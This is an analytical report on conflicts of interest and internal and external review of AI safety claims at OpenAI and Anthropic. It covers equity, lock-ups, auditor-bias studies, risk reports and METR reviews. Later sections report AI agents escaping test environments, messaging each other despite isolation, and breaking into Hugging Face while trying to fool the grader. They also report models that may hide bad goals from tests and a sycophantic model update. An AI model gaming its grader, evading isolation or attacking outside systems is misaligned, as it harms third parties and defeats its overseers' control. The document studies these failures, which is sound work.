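Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded the day after Piper's report. In the statement quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that the company had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity", that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Piper then published company documents from 2023 that granted these powers and carried Altman's signature, though he may have signed them without reading that part.

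On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from the ban on criticizing the company, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The ban remained for those whose agreements also barred the company from criticizing them.

Altman said that OpenAI never used the power, but this doesn't show that the threat had no effect, because a company doesn't need to carry out a threat that everyone obeys. The agreement also forbade people to mention it, so outsiders could easily have mistaken former employees' silence for approval. Their silence matters because former staff may know about a problem and no longer answer to the managers responsible for it, like the former employees who helped expose Theranos.

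### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to VentureBeat, eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind.

They asked AI companies not to ban criticism about risks or punish it by interfering with vested equity. They wanted an anonymous way for staff to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organization, and a culture in which staff could discuss risks in public as long as they protected trade secrets. Most contentiously, they asked companies not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

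William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, explains the distinction behind these requests in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He defines trade secrets as information that another organization could use to copy a system. Confidential information is much broader. It includes internal discussions, and details of safety systems that give the company no competitive advantage. A company can protect its trade secrets with an ordinary confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's exit terms also covered opinions, including criticism based entirely on public facts.

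The letter's signers asked for much less than communalism would require, since they did not claim a right to publish their research. But a company could reasonably object to their last request, because an employee may have seen only part of the evidence, may misjudge it, or may reveal something that helps an attacker. The signers partly accepted this objection and agreed that people should first use an adequate anonymous process if the company had one.

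### How much researchers now own

Investors valued OpenAI at about $80 billion when Piper's story appeared and at $852 billion by August 2026. By then, many of its staff had become rich while the company was still private. In October 2025 about 600 people sold $6.6 billion of equity, according to 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026). About 75 of them reached the limit of $30 million each, and the others averaged $8.3 million. Only staff who had held their equity for at least two years could sell. 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself bought roughly $7 billion more from current and former employees in August 2026.

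These sales reduce the sellers' conflict of interest, because cash doesn't lose value when the company has bad news. A researcher with $30 million in cash can risk annoying a manager. For newer colleagues who could not take part, most of their wealth depends on the company.

Anthropic's staff now own shares with a public price. On 18 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a public offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, fewer than 24 million of them from existing shareholders. After its banks took up an option to buy more, the final total was 1.127 billion shares, worth about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The company's 5,300 employees together hold an estimated $232 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). An even split would give each about $44 million, though early recruits hold far more than recent ones.

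Most of these shares are still in a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a period after a company goes public. Employees other than the seven co-founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. Canelakes (2026) explains in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the restrictions last up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 for the co-founders. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that a draft of the prospectus also listed possible earlier sales 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the final version. Those dates would fall between mid-December and early February. Shareholders have a reason to hope that no bad news comes out before each date.

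Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that if Anthropic makes safety decisions that hurt its profits, its share price will react and investors will have reasons to put pressure on the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on the first day of trading to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he said. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the document written for investors was less emphatic and played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

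Many of Anthropic's shareholders intend to give much of their wealth away. About half the staff take part in a donation programme in which the company matches the shares they pledge, three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. The co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, which ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) values at $112 billion at the offer price. But Canelakes points out that the company's filing describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

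### What an unwelcome finding could cost

In a hypothetical example, a safety researcher holds 50,000 vested shares at $100 each, worth $5 million in total. She finds a dangerous flaw in a model about to go on sale. If she reports it, the company will have to delay the launch, and the share price will fall by 4%, or $4.

| The researcher's position (invented figures) | Cost to her | Cost to charity |
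|---|---|---|
| Holds all 50,000 shares | $200,000 | None |
| Has already sold 10% | $180,000 | None |
| Has pledged 40%, with a three-to-one match | $120,000 | $320,000 |
| Could lose all her equity for speaking out, as at OpenAI before May 2024 | Up to $5,000,000 | None |

The possible loss under terms like OpenAI's is 25 times the loss from the fall in price. Such terms can frighten someone who wouldn't worry about an ordinary bad day on the stock market.

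The donation pledge cuts the researcher's own loss to $120,000, but the charity loses $320,000, because it will own 80,000 shares once the company has matched her 20,000. If she cares about the charity as much as her own money, she has more reason to protect the share price than before she pledged. The pledge makes her motive less selfish, but it doesn't make her disinterested in Merton's sense, because it adds no outside control on her judgment.

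The assumption of a 4% fall favors the argument, because most safety findings would not move the share price and one researcher's report is rarely decisive. The people who decide whether to launch have much more money at stake. A co-founder with $20 billion in shares would lose $800 million in the same fall.

### Fear, bias and selection

A researcher who hides a finding for fear of losing her shares knows what she is hiding, and may tell someone once the threat is gone. OpenAI removed one such threat in 2024, but managers can still decide who gets the next equity grant, and employees who are dismissed still lose their unvested equity.

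Unconscious bias is harder to detect, because the researcher believes her own report. Safety tests often give ambiguous results. If a model does something alarming in two runs out of a hundred, she has to decide whether it is a real tendency or a fault in the test. She might look hard for a fault after a bad result but accept a good result without checking it. A colleague who checks her arithmetic will find nothing wrong.

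Departures can distort a company's conclusions even if every employee is honest and unafraid. If the people most worried about a model leave, those who remain will judge it more favourably on average. By Kokotajlo's count in 2024, OpenAI had lost nearly half its long-term safety staff. Miles Brundage, who led the company's preparations for highly capable AI, left that October. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he said he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish, though he still thought OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a protest outside Anthropic on the day of its flotation. The speakers included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned over safety two months earlier.

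These departures are suggestive, but people in AI change jobs often, and some worried researchers stay because they think they can do more good inside. Vesting can also delay selection, since a doubter may stay another year to collect the next instalment. She is then present when the company discusses the model, but has a strong reason not to object. Measuring selection would require comparing how often people who had raised objections left with how often their colleagues did, and only the company has those records.

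### Experiments on conflicts of interest

Psychologists have tested for unconscious bias in people playing auditors, who check a company's accounts for the benefit of others. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, describes two of these experiments.

In one experiment, students read the same information about a fictional company that was for sale. Some played the buyer or the seller, and others played an auditor working for one side. The researchers asked the auditors to estimate the company's true value privately, and paid them according to how close they came to the judgment of impartial experts. The sellers' auditors still gave estimates 30% higher on average than the buyers' auditors did. The auditors lost money by favouring their clients, so they presumably believed their own estimates.

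In the other, 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous pieces of accounting. Half imagined that they had been hired by the company whose accounts they were judging, and the other half imagined that a different company had hired them. Those who imagined being hired by the company were 30% more likely to find that its accounts followed the rules.

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). One person saw a jar of coins briefly from a distance and had to guess what the coins were worth, after an adviser who had a closer look suggested a figure. On average, advisers suggested about $16 when they earned more for an accurate guess, about $20 when they earned more for a high guess, and about $24 when they earned more for a high guess and the guesser knew it.

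The guessers discounted the advice once they knew about the conflict, but not by enough. Their average guess rose from about $17 to about $18, and disclosure left them worse off overall. Advisers may have exaggerated because they expected the guessers to discount their advice. They may also have felt entitled to exaggerate because they had given fair warning.

Disclosure doesn't always backfire. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Many who knew they would have to disclose a conflict chose not to have one. A disclosure requirement might therefore work quite well on a researcher who is free to sell her shares, but badly on one in a lock-up.

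Readers can also overreact to financial interests. In a 2012 study, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues showed 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and funding source. The doctors trusted trials less when a drug company had paid for them, even when the trials were rigorous. Some suspicion is sensible because sponsored trials often favour the sponsor's product. But under universalism, the doctors should have judged the trials by their methods, which the summaries described.

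How much of this applies to AI is uncertain. The accounting experiments involved little or no money, and most were short role-playing exercises. An AI researcher works for the same employer for years and may own millions of dollars of its shares, so the effect could be larger. But many safety researchers took their jobs because they think AI is dangerous, and they can earn colleagues' respect by finding a serious flaw. This could cancel or even reverse the bias. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on AI safety staff. A developer could do so cheaply by giving the same test transcripts to people with and without shares and hiding which company's model produced them.

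The effect probably also depends on the type of test. There is little room for opinion when a program counts how many hacking tasks a model completes, but plenty when someone has to judge whether a model behaves well only because it has noticed that it is being tested. Developers increasingly have to make this second kind of judgment.

The coin jars suggest a different remedy, which is to let people check for themselves. The guessers relied on a conflicted adviser because they could not examine the jar. If they had had time to count the coins, they would not have needed to know how anyone else was paid.

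### Could shares make researchers more careful?

Defenders of equity argue that it gives staff a reason to think about the long term, because a disaster would hurt the share price far more than a delayed launch. Shareholders should therefore want to find dangerous flaws early. Anthropic also markets itself as the careful company, and would lose customers if it hid a serious problem.

Reporting the flaw costs the hypothetical researcher $200,000. Suppose that if she hides it and it later causes an accident, her equity will lose half its value, or $2.5 million. Considering only money, she should report the flaw if she thinks the chance of such an accident is above 8%, since 8% of $2.5 million is $200,000.

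But this assumes that she still owns the shares when the accident happens. If her lock-up ends in May and the accident comes in August, she may have sold everything by then, and the loss falls on whoever bought from her. US law forbids employees from trading on important nonpublic information, but a researcher who has persuaded herself that the flaw is minor may not think the law applies. The argument is stronger when staff have to hold their shares for longer, but they then also have more to fear from a bad result today.

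The financial incentive to prevent harm works worst for the largest dangers. A share price can't fall below zero, however many people outside the company an accident harms. Shareholders have good reason to prevent a scandal that would cost them half their money. But if a catastrophe would already bankrupt the company, they have no additional financial reason to prevent one a thousand times worse.

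Critics of AI companies have interests too. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies and will matter more if people think the companies need such benchmarks. Former employees may want to justify leaving. Nonprofits that warn about AI have to raise money from donors who worry about it.

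Neither Adler's job nor a researcher's shares can show whether an argument is right. But an outside critic usually argues from public evidence, which anyone can examine for slant, while a developer often asks people to trust a conclusion drawn from evidence that only its own shareholders have seen. Former employees who describe confidential meetings are closer to the developer's position, and their accounts call for the same care.

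TechCrunch estimated that Anthropic employees had pledged to donate about $23 billion of stock, not counting the company's matching donations. If some of this goes to organizations that study AI safety, the people best placed to criticize Anthropic will also have a financial interest in its share price.

### Pressure that has nothing to do with shares

Tom Cunningham, an economist who studied how people use ChatGPT, left OpenAI in September 2025. WIRED, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the company had become more guarded about releasing research on the economic harm AI might do. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, Cunningham wrote in a farewell message that his team faced a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other team member had left.

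After the researcher left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in a memo that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems. OpenAI said its economic research had expanded and was still rigorous. Outsiders can't tell how many studies OpenAI held back or how many papers Google blocked.

These accounts contain no sign that anyone feared for their equity. The pressure came from what OpenAI wanted its research to do. A study predicting large job losses could invite regulation and put off customers, and the economists' team reported to the executive in charge of the company's dealings with governments and the public. A charity with no shares could treat its researchers the same way. Google's request for a "positive tone" was the same kind of pressure.

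Cunningham works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. He is now free to criticize developers and, like Adler, has a career outside them.

### What could be done

Judges and journal editors routinely recuse themselves from decisions in which they have a stake. Recusal is difficult inside an AI company because nearly everyone has shares, and the people who know a model best often have the most. A company could still prevent employees with the most shares, and managers whose bonuses depend on a model's launch, from making the final decision on a safety claim.

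A developer could state in each system card how much equity the card's main authors hold, in broad bands. This would take little effort, and medical journals already require something similar. But the coin experiment gives reason to doubt that it would help much. Readers already know that Anthropic's staff own Anthropic shares, and an exact figure would not tell them how much to discount a particular result.

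Blind trusts suit politicians with varied investments. An independent trustee buys and sells without telling the owner, so the owner eventually cannot know which decisions would be profitable to them. But a researcher who puts Anthropic shares into a trust knows what is in it until the trustee sells them, which the trustee can't do during a lock-up. It would be simpler to pay the people who approve safety claims in cash, or to let them exchange their shares early for a fund that owns many companies. Some would object to missing out if the share price rose, so the company might have to pay them more.

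None of these measures would have helped Cunningham, and selling researchers' shares does not correct the selection effect if the worried researchers have already left. Solving those problems requires the people who judge a safety claim to be independent of the managers who want to make it.

Anthropic has a body with some of this independence. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the document that registers shares for sale, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust of "financially disinterested trustees" who can elect a majority of the board. But the trustees may not read test transcripts, and they depend on the staff to tell them what is wrong. NPR adds that the co-founders can dissolve the trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them. Tallarita worries that founders and employees could join forces against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model. The people with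 the most to lose from a falling share price could then remove the financially disinterested trustees.

Outside assessors who own no equity avoid part of this problem, and US rules already bar accountants from owning shares in the companies they audit. Some evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI have their own independence rules. But a ban on shares is not enough if the assessor depends on the developer for the next contract or for continued access. The 139 auditors in the experiment owned no shares in the company they were judging, but their verdicts still changed when they imagined that it had hired them.

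## Anthropic's risk reports and review inside the company

Jan Hendrik Schön's colleagues at Bell Labs were better placed than anyone else to catch his fraud, but most of them missed it. Frontier AI developers still rely on colleagues to check many of their safety claims, because few other people can see the evidence. Anthropic has let outsiders see an unusual amount of this checking. Since October 2025 it has published risk reports that present evidence and arguments about how much danger its models pose. An internal team critiques the reports, and METR, which later placed staff inside the company, has reviewed several of them.

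### What colleagues know that referees don't

A journal referee may spend only a few hours on a manuscript, rarely sees the raw data, and never sees the experiments that the authors left out. DeepSeek's referees were unusually demanding but still could not check whether R1 had learned from OpenAI's models. A DeepSeek employee could have searched the training data. Colleagues can also run the model, read test transcripts, and ask a test's designer why a number looks odd. Most importantly, they may know about a test that went badly and was left out of the report. Ziman complained that industrial scientists don't have to tell the whole truth, and only people who already know what happened can notice an omission.

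Insiders also review work quickly, which matters when a model may be obsolete before a journal finds referees. Where a company has good reason to keep a method secret, only people it gives access to can check claims about that method.

But this knowledge is useful only if the people who have it are willing to speak and somebody has to listen. Internal review can work under four conditions. The reviewers need to be independent of the managers who want to launch the product, including in decisions about the reviewers' pay and promotion. They need to see the evidence itself as well as the report's summary of it. They need a written record of their objections and the replies, so that others can see later who was right. And they need the power to delay a launch, or direct access to someone who has that power and will use it.

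### The 2025 pilot

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) say they wrote Anthropic's first risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, to practise both writing a full safety argument and having other people review it. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing catastrophic risks, would require such an argument once its models could do enough AI research by themselves. Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4 could not yet do so, and no launch depended on the report's result.

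One Anthropic risk report examined whether a model, acting on its own, might contribute to a later catastrophe, for instance by corrupting the company's safety research. It considered nine ways this could happen and concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible.

All four authors worked on the report for Anthropic. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review for the Alignment Stress-Testing Team, whose job is to look for weaknesses in the company's safety work. Anthropic (2025) states in the report that this team, METR, and the company's technical staff more broadly could read every passage redacted from the public version. Access for the wider staff is a useful safeguard because many people who knew the facts could notice a false statement.

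Anthropic published both reviews with the report. The reviewers accepted its conclusion about the level of risk but doubted some of the arguments for it. Bowman and colleagues replied that they largely agreed with the reviews, though not with every concern, and that more time might have settled some of the disagreements. This public exchange with named critics was much like one in a good journal.

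The review's weak point was its timing, because Anthropic had released Opus 4 in May 2025 and METR's official review began on 20 August. A very critical review would have embarrassed the company but could not have delayed the release.

### A wrong answer about training

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is a check on the internal process. METR received the unredacted report, a draft of the Stress-Testing Team's review, samples of data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind the decision that Opus 4 had not crossed the policy's threshold. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its judgment would depend on, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability during tests.

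Anthropic completed the checklist. Its answers are confidential, but METR asked the company to let employees read them. METR also asked to interview staff who had not seen the answers, to check whether their accounts matched. METR had conducted only one interview by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistency.

One of the company's answers turned out to be unreliable. To learn what a model intends, developers often read the reasoning it writes before it acts. This works less well if training has rewarded or punished the model for what it writes there, because the model may learn to write reassuring things. Anthropic first told METR that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found evidence that this might be wrong, and revised parts of the report.

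Colleagues with access to the training records could have found this on their own. METR does not say whether the Stress-Testing Team had asked the same question, but people at Anthropic had evidently believed something doubtful until an outsider asked them to support it.

A closely related problem recurred. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), quotes the company's disclosure that models' written reasoning had accidentally reached the process that scores their work during training. This affected 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and smaller shares for five other models. Anthropic acknowledged that it had believed almost all such leaks were removed, but then found more. METR's question in 2025 had exposed one mistake but had not given the company a reliable way to find others.

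### How METR judged the redactions

METR judged Anthropic's redactions by the kind and amount of material removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the company's legitimate interests outweighed the public's interest in knowing, and whether any of the missing text was relevant to METR's own disagreements with the report.

METR found the pilot's redactions small, accurately marked and reasonable. They included details of how Anthropic filtered its training data and how one model differed from the next. But METR asked the company to summarize how it had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between two generations of models. In the public version, Anthropic added that it had given METR an estimate of the growth in training compute, but it did not publish the figure.

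METR said this estimate and some details about Opus 4.1 were the only redacted material that mattered to its assessment. It also said it could not directly verify the estimate, so readers have to trust METR's account, which relied on Anthropic's word.

METR's criticism reduced the number of issues in its review. An earlier version listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed three significant and nine minor, a few of them new. The main remaining disagreement was over whether Opus 4 could be following bad goals almost by instinct, without writing down any reasoning about them. METR thought this was unlikely, but that the company's tests might not reveal it.

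### A review that began after the launch

In the log of changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a new model had crossed the threshold for AI research, and that the decision required more subjective judgment than it would like. By February 2026 it had therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5. It released Opus 4.6 on 5 February and published its sabotage risk report on the model on 10 February. METR's official review began the next day.

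METR sent Anthropic its draft on 25 February, and Anthropic gave METR a revised report on 3 March. In response, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again accepts that the risk was very low, but adds that METR would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

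METR was sensible to use all the evidence it had. But some of it existed only because Anthropic had released the model, so it could not have supported the decision to release.

METR also relied on answers that readers can't see. It asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and withdrew or softened several objections after private replies. In one reply, Anthropic said that an experiment in the report had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at a worrying skill than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill but slightly more suspicious of the other experiments. METR remained uncertain about one of the report's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests.

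The public version had five redactions, and METR thought that restoring the redacted text would not have helped readers much. But it suggested a more accurate label for one redaction and said Anthropic could have released some information from another with little downside.

Anthropic could also control what METR published. The two organizations had a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked each review for confidential information. Anthropic changed nothing in 2025. In March 2026 METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. During both 2026 reviews the company had a general right to veto publication. It let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed a veto. METR wants to limit the company's control to redactions in future. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says the nonprofit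 accepts no payment for this work, although developers give it free use of their models.

### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

METR's most critical review was of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which covered several kinds of catastrophic danger. If AI could do the work of AI researchers, progress might become too fast for anyone to manage safely. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate this work and was not very close to doing so.

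Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to measure Opus 4.6's research ability, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met this threshold.

At first, three of them had said it was likely and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one of the five never directly answered the question again. The correct result was fifteen negative answers and one missing answer.

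Anthropic had selected these employees for a second conversation because their answers implied more risk. Some of the other eleven might also have misunderstood the question and given answers that implied too little risk. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that anyone had applied strong pressure. But checking only the unwelcome answers can bias a survey even without pressure.

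The answer choices were a bigger problem, because the most reassuring one was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have produced the same result as sixteen who each put it at 1%. Anthropic also told the respondents that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

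METR (2026) agreed with the company's conclusion but did not think the report had established it. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only the report to go on. It agreed because of its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field of research. METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research dangerously while people still chose the direction of the research, so ruling out full automation was not enough.

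Anthropic's staff had already reviewed the report, and METR received their review as part of a confidential document. The miscount still reached the public version. The internal reviewers may have missed it, or they may have objected and been overruled. Outsiders could tell which if Anthropic had published its internal review, as it did for the pilot.

METR published two versions of its own review on 8 May, three months after the launch of Opus 4.6 and a month after Anthropic announced the much stronger Mythos Preview. The first version, which METR recommended, assessed the report as it stood. The second allowed for a correction that METR expected Anthropic to make. In that version METR found no problem with how Anthropic had presented its evidence, so readers who saw only the second version would not have learned of the mistake.

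### Who makes the decision at Anthropic

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, the company's own experts draft each Risk Report, and the company promises to collect criticism from other staff. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, read the report with this criticism and make the final decision. They then send everything to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and trust must approve a report only if the company relies heavily on the argument that its competitors would create much the same danger anyway.

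The internal critics can therefore be sure that powerful people will receive their objections, but they cannot stop a launch. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, is also a co-founder with billions of dollars in shares. The policy once limited his discretion more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026 and now says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks best.

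An outside review is required only when a model can dramatically speed up AI research and the report is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusion. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their income and reputation must not depend entirely on AI companies. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review of any Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewer. TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the trust did not request one for the August 2026 report.

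### What the August 2026 report disclosed

In that report Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from models acting against its wishes from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed several embarrassing failures. For almost a year, its filters against biological weapons had not covered 133 million exchanges with about 50,000 people who rated its models' answers for a contractor. The company had also, not for the first time, trained several models on transcripts of AI misbehaviour that it had meant to exclude.

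Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the reports, but he was moderately reassured because Anthropic had volunteered so much bad news. He said this held only if the company had not silently left out the worst of it. Readers of the public version can't check whether it did, though an insider with wide access might be able to.

Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed the August report. According to TNW, it had access to details of an incident that Anthropic redacted from the public version, and rated the incident as important. Claude owns no shares in Anthropic and can read a report of nearly 200 pages in minutes. But Anthropic trained it, and the report was largely about whether such models can be trusted. Claude's criticisms are useful where people can verify them, but its approval of anything they can't verify is weak evidence.

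In May, Anthropic had also changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" the people making them, and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. TNW reports that in August the company thought its models might give such people significant help but did not meet the new threshold. This resembles changing a drug trial's main outcome after seeing some of the data. The new wording may well fit the danger better, and Anthropic recorded the change publicly with a date, which SmithKline Beecham did not do for its four extra outcomes in Study 329. An outside reviewer could have asked whether the company would have made the same change if its models had been further from the old threshold.

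Internal review also missed some incidents. During tests in 2026, some of Anthropic's models got out onto the internet and attacked real systems. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, noted that the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. OpenAI disclosed a similar failure on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to begin searching its records two days later and find the incidents.

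### Competitors as reviewers

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some of the usual filters switched off. Both published their findings on 27 August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help simulated users with harmful requests. It also reported that o3, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. OpenAI found that Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but gave more wrong answers.

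Merton expected competitors to look for one another's mistakes, and Anthropic and OpenAI had good reason to do so. Google, by contrast, reportedly blocked some papers about weaknesses in other companies' systems. Anthropic's praise for o3 is especially believable because it went against the company's interests. Its criticism of OpenAI's other models calls for more caution, since each company had developed its tests mainly on its own models, and a test can be unfair to a model its designers know less well.

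The testers had little more access than a well-supplied customer. They could not examine how the other company had trained its models or find out which internal tests had gone badly. The models were already on sale, so the results could not delay their release. The exercise also depended on goodwill between fierce competitors. At the start of August, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though it said it would still allow safety testing.

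### OpenAI's committees

OpenAI set up a Preparedness team in 2023 to measure whether its models could help people with dangerous tasks such as making weapons or breaking into computers. A committee of employees called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and advises the company's executives, who decide whether to launch. A committee of the board can delay a release. An OpenAI spokesperson said in 2025 that the advisory group's leaders serve one-year terms, to combine experience with fresh views. Rotation may keep these leaders from getting too close to the people who build the models, but a leader who expects to work for one of those people the next year has a reason to avoid antagonizing them.

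Such bodies can do little if the company launches without them or overrules them. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without first consulting a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft initially denied this, then confirmed it.

In April 2025 some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that an update to GPT-4o felt slightly off. The company gave more weight to figures showing that users who tried the update liked it, and released it. Within days it began withdrawing the update because it flattered people and agreed with almost anything they said. OpenAI publicly admitted that it had made the wrong decision, and promised to let such concerns block a launch even when the measurements looked good.

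OpenAI's safety teams have also tended to be short-lived. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. Leike complained that safety had increasingly "taken a backseat" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI dissolved the team the same month.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up the Preparedness team too. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself, who all reported to its head of safety.

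Both accounts may describe the same arrangement. Specialists who sit with the teams building the models may hear about a problem sooner than a separate department would, but they may also come to share those teams' deadlines. OpenAI does not routinely publish the advisory group's recommendations, so outsiders can't tell whether the group's advice has changed since the reorganization or how often the company's leaders reject it.

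### Testing the reviewers against the four conditions

| Reviewer | Independence from the product line | Access | Public record | Power to delay a launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Stress-Testing Team | Separate team, same employer | Unredacted reports and the staff who wrote them | Full review of the 2025 pilot | None of its own; the chief executive and one officer decide |
| METR, reviewing the risk reports | Outside nonprofit, unpaid for the work | Unredacted reports and answers to its questions | Full reviews, with a company veto in 2026 | None |
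| OpenAI and Anthropic, testing each other | Direct competitors | Public models with some filters off | Findings from both companies | None |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Employees who advise their own leaders | Internal test results | Few of its recommendations | Advice only; a board committee can delay |

More independent reviewers tend to get less access, because a company is most willing to show its secrets to people it can fire. METR's reviews suggest that a confidentiality agreement can considerably reduce this trade-off. METR saw nearly everything it asked for and still called the evidence in one report inadequate. But its reviews took about four to ten weeks, and a developer can release a new model in that time.

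The power to delay a launch is the one condition that no reviewer in the table meets, and companies have an understandable reason to withhold it. A reviewer who can stop a launch has little to lose by being too cautious, while the company loses customers every week it waits. A milder rule would avoid most of this problem. The company could require its leaders to answer each significant objection in writing before a launch, and to publish the exchange afterwards with dangerous details removed. They could still overrule the reviewers, but they would have to give reasons that others could later compare with what happened.

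Such a rule would not protect reviewers from managers who can reassign or dismiss them. Banks usually address part of this problem by having the head of internal audit report to a board committee, and executives can't remove that person without the committee's agreement. Anthropic could give its trustees the same say over the head of the Stress-Testing Team. OpenAI could give the board committee that can already delay a launch the same say over whoever leads its own internal review.

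## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

Outsiders who examine a closed company depend on what its staff will tell them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let METR investigate a serious failure of its models. Five weeks after METR published its findings, news broke that OpenAI had fired METR's technical contact at the company and two colleagues. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers say the company punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outsiders.

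### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. About 1,200 AI agents, which the company had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, and broke into its servers. Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible and were looking for a way to fool the program that graded their work.

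In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI calls the break-in the most severe activity of its kind that it has found and attributes it mainly to a research model used only internally. The company first treated it as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developer did not want, to solve hard tasks.

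Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI acknowledged that in late May it saw models escaping their test environment and let the evaluation run.

### What METR learned from the staff

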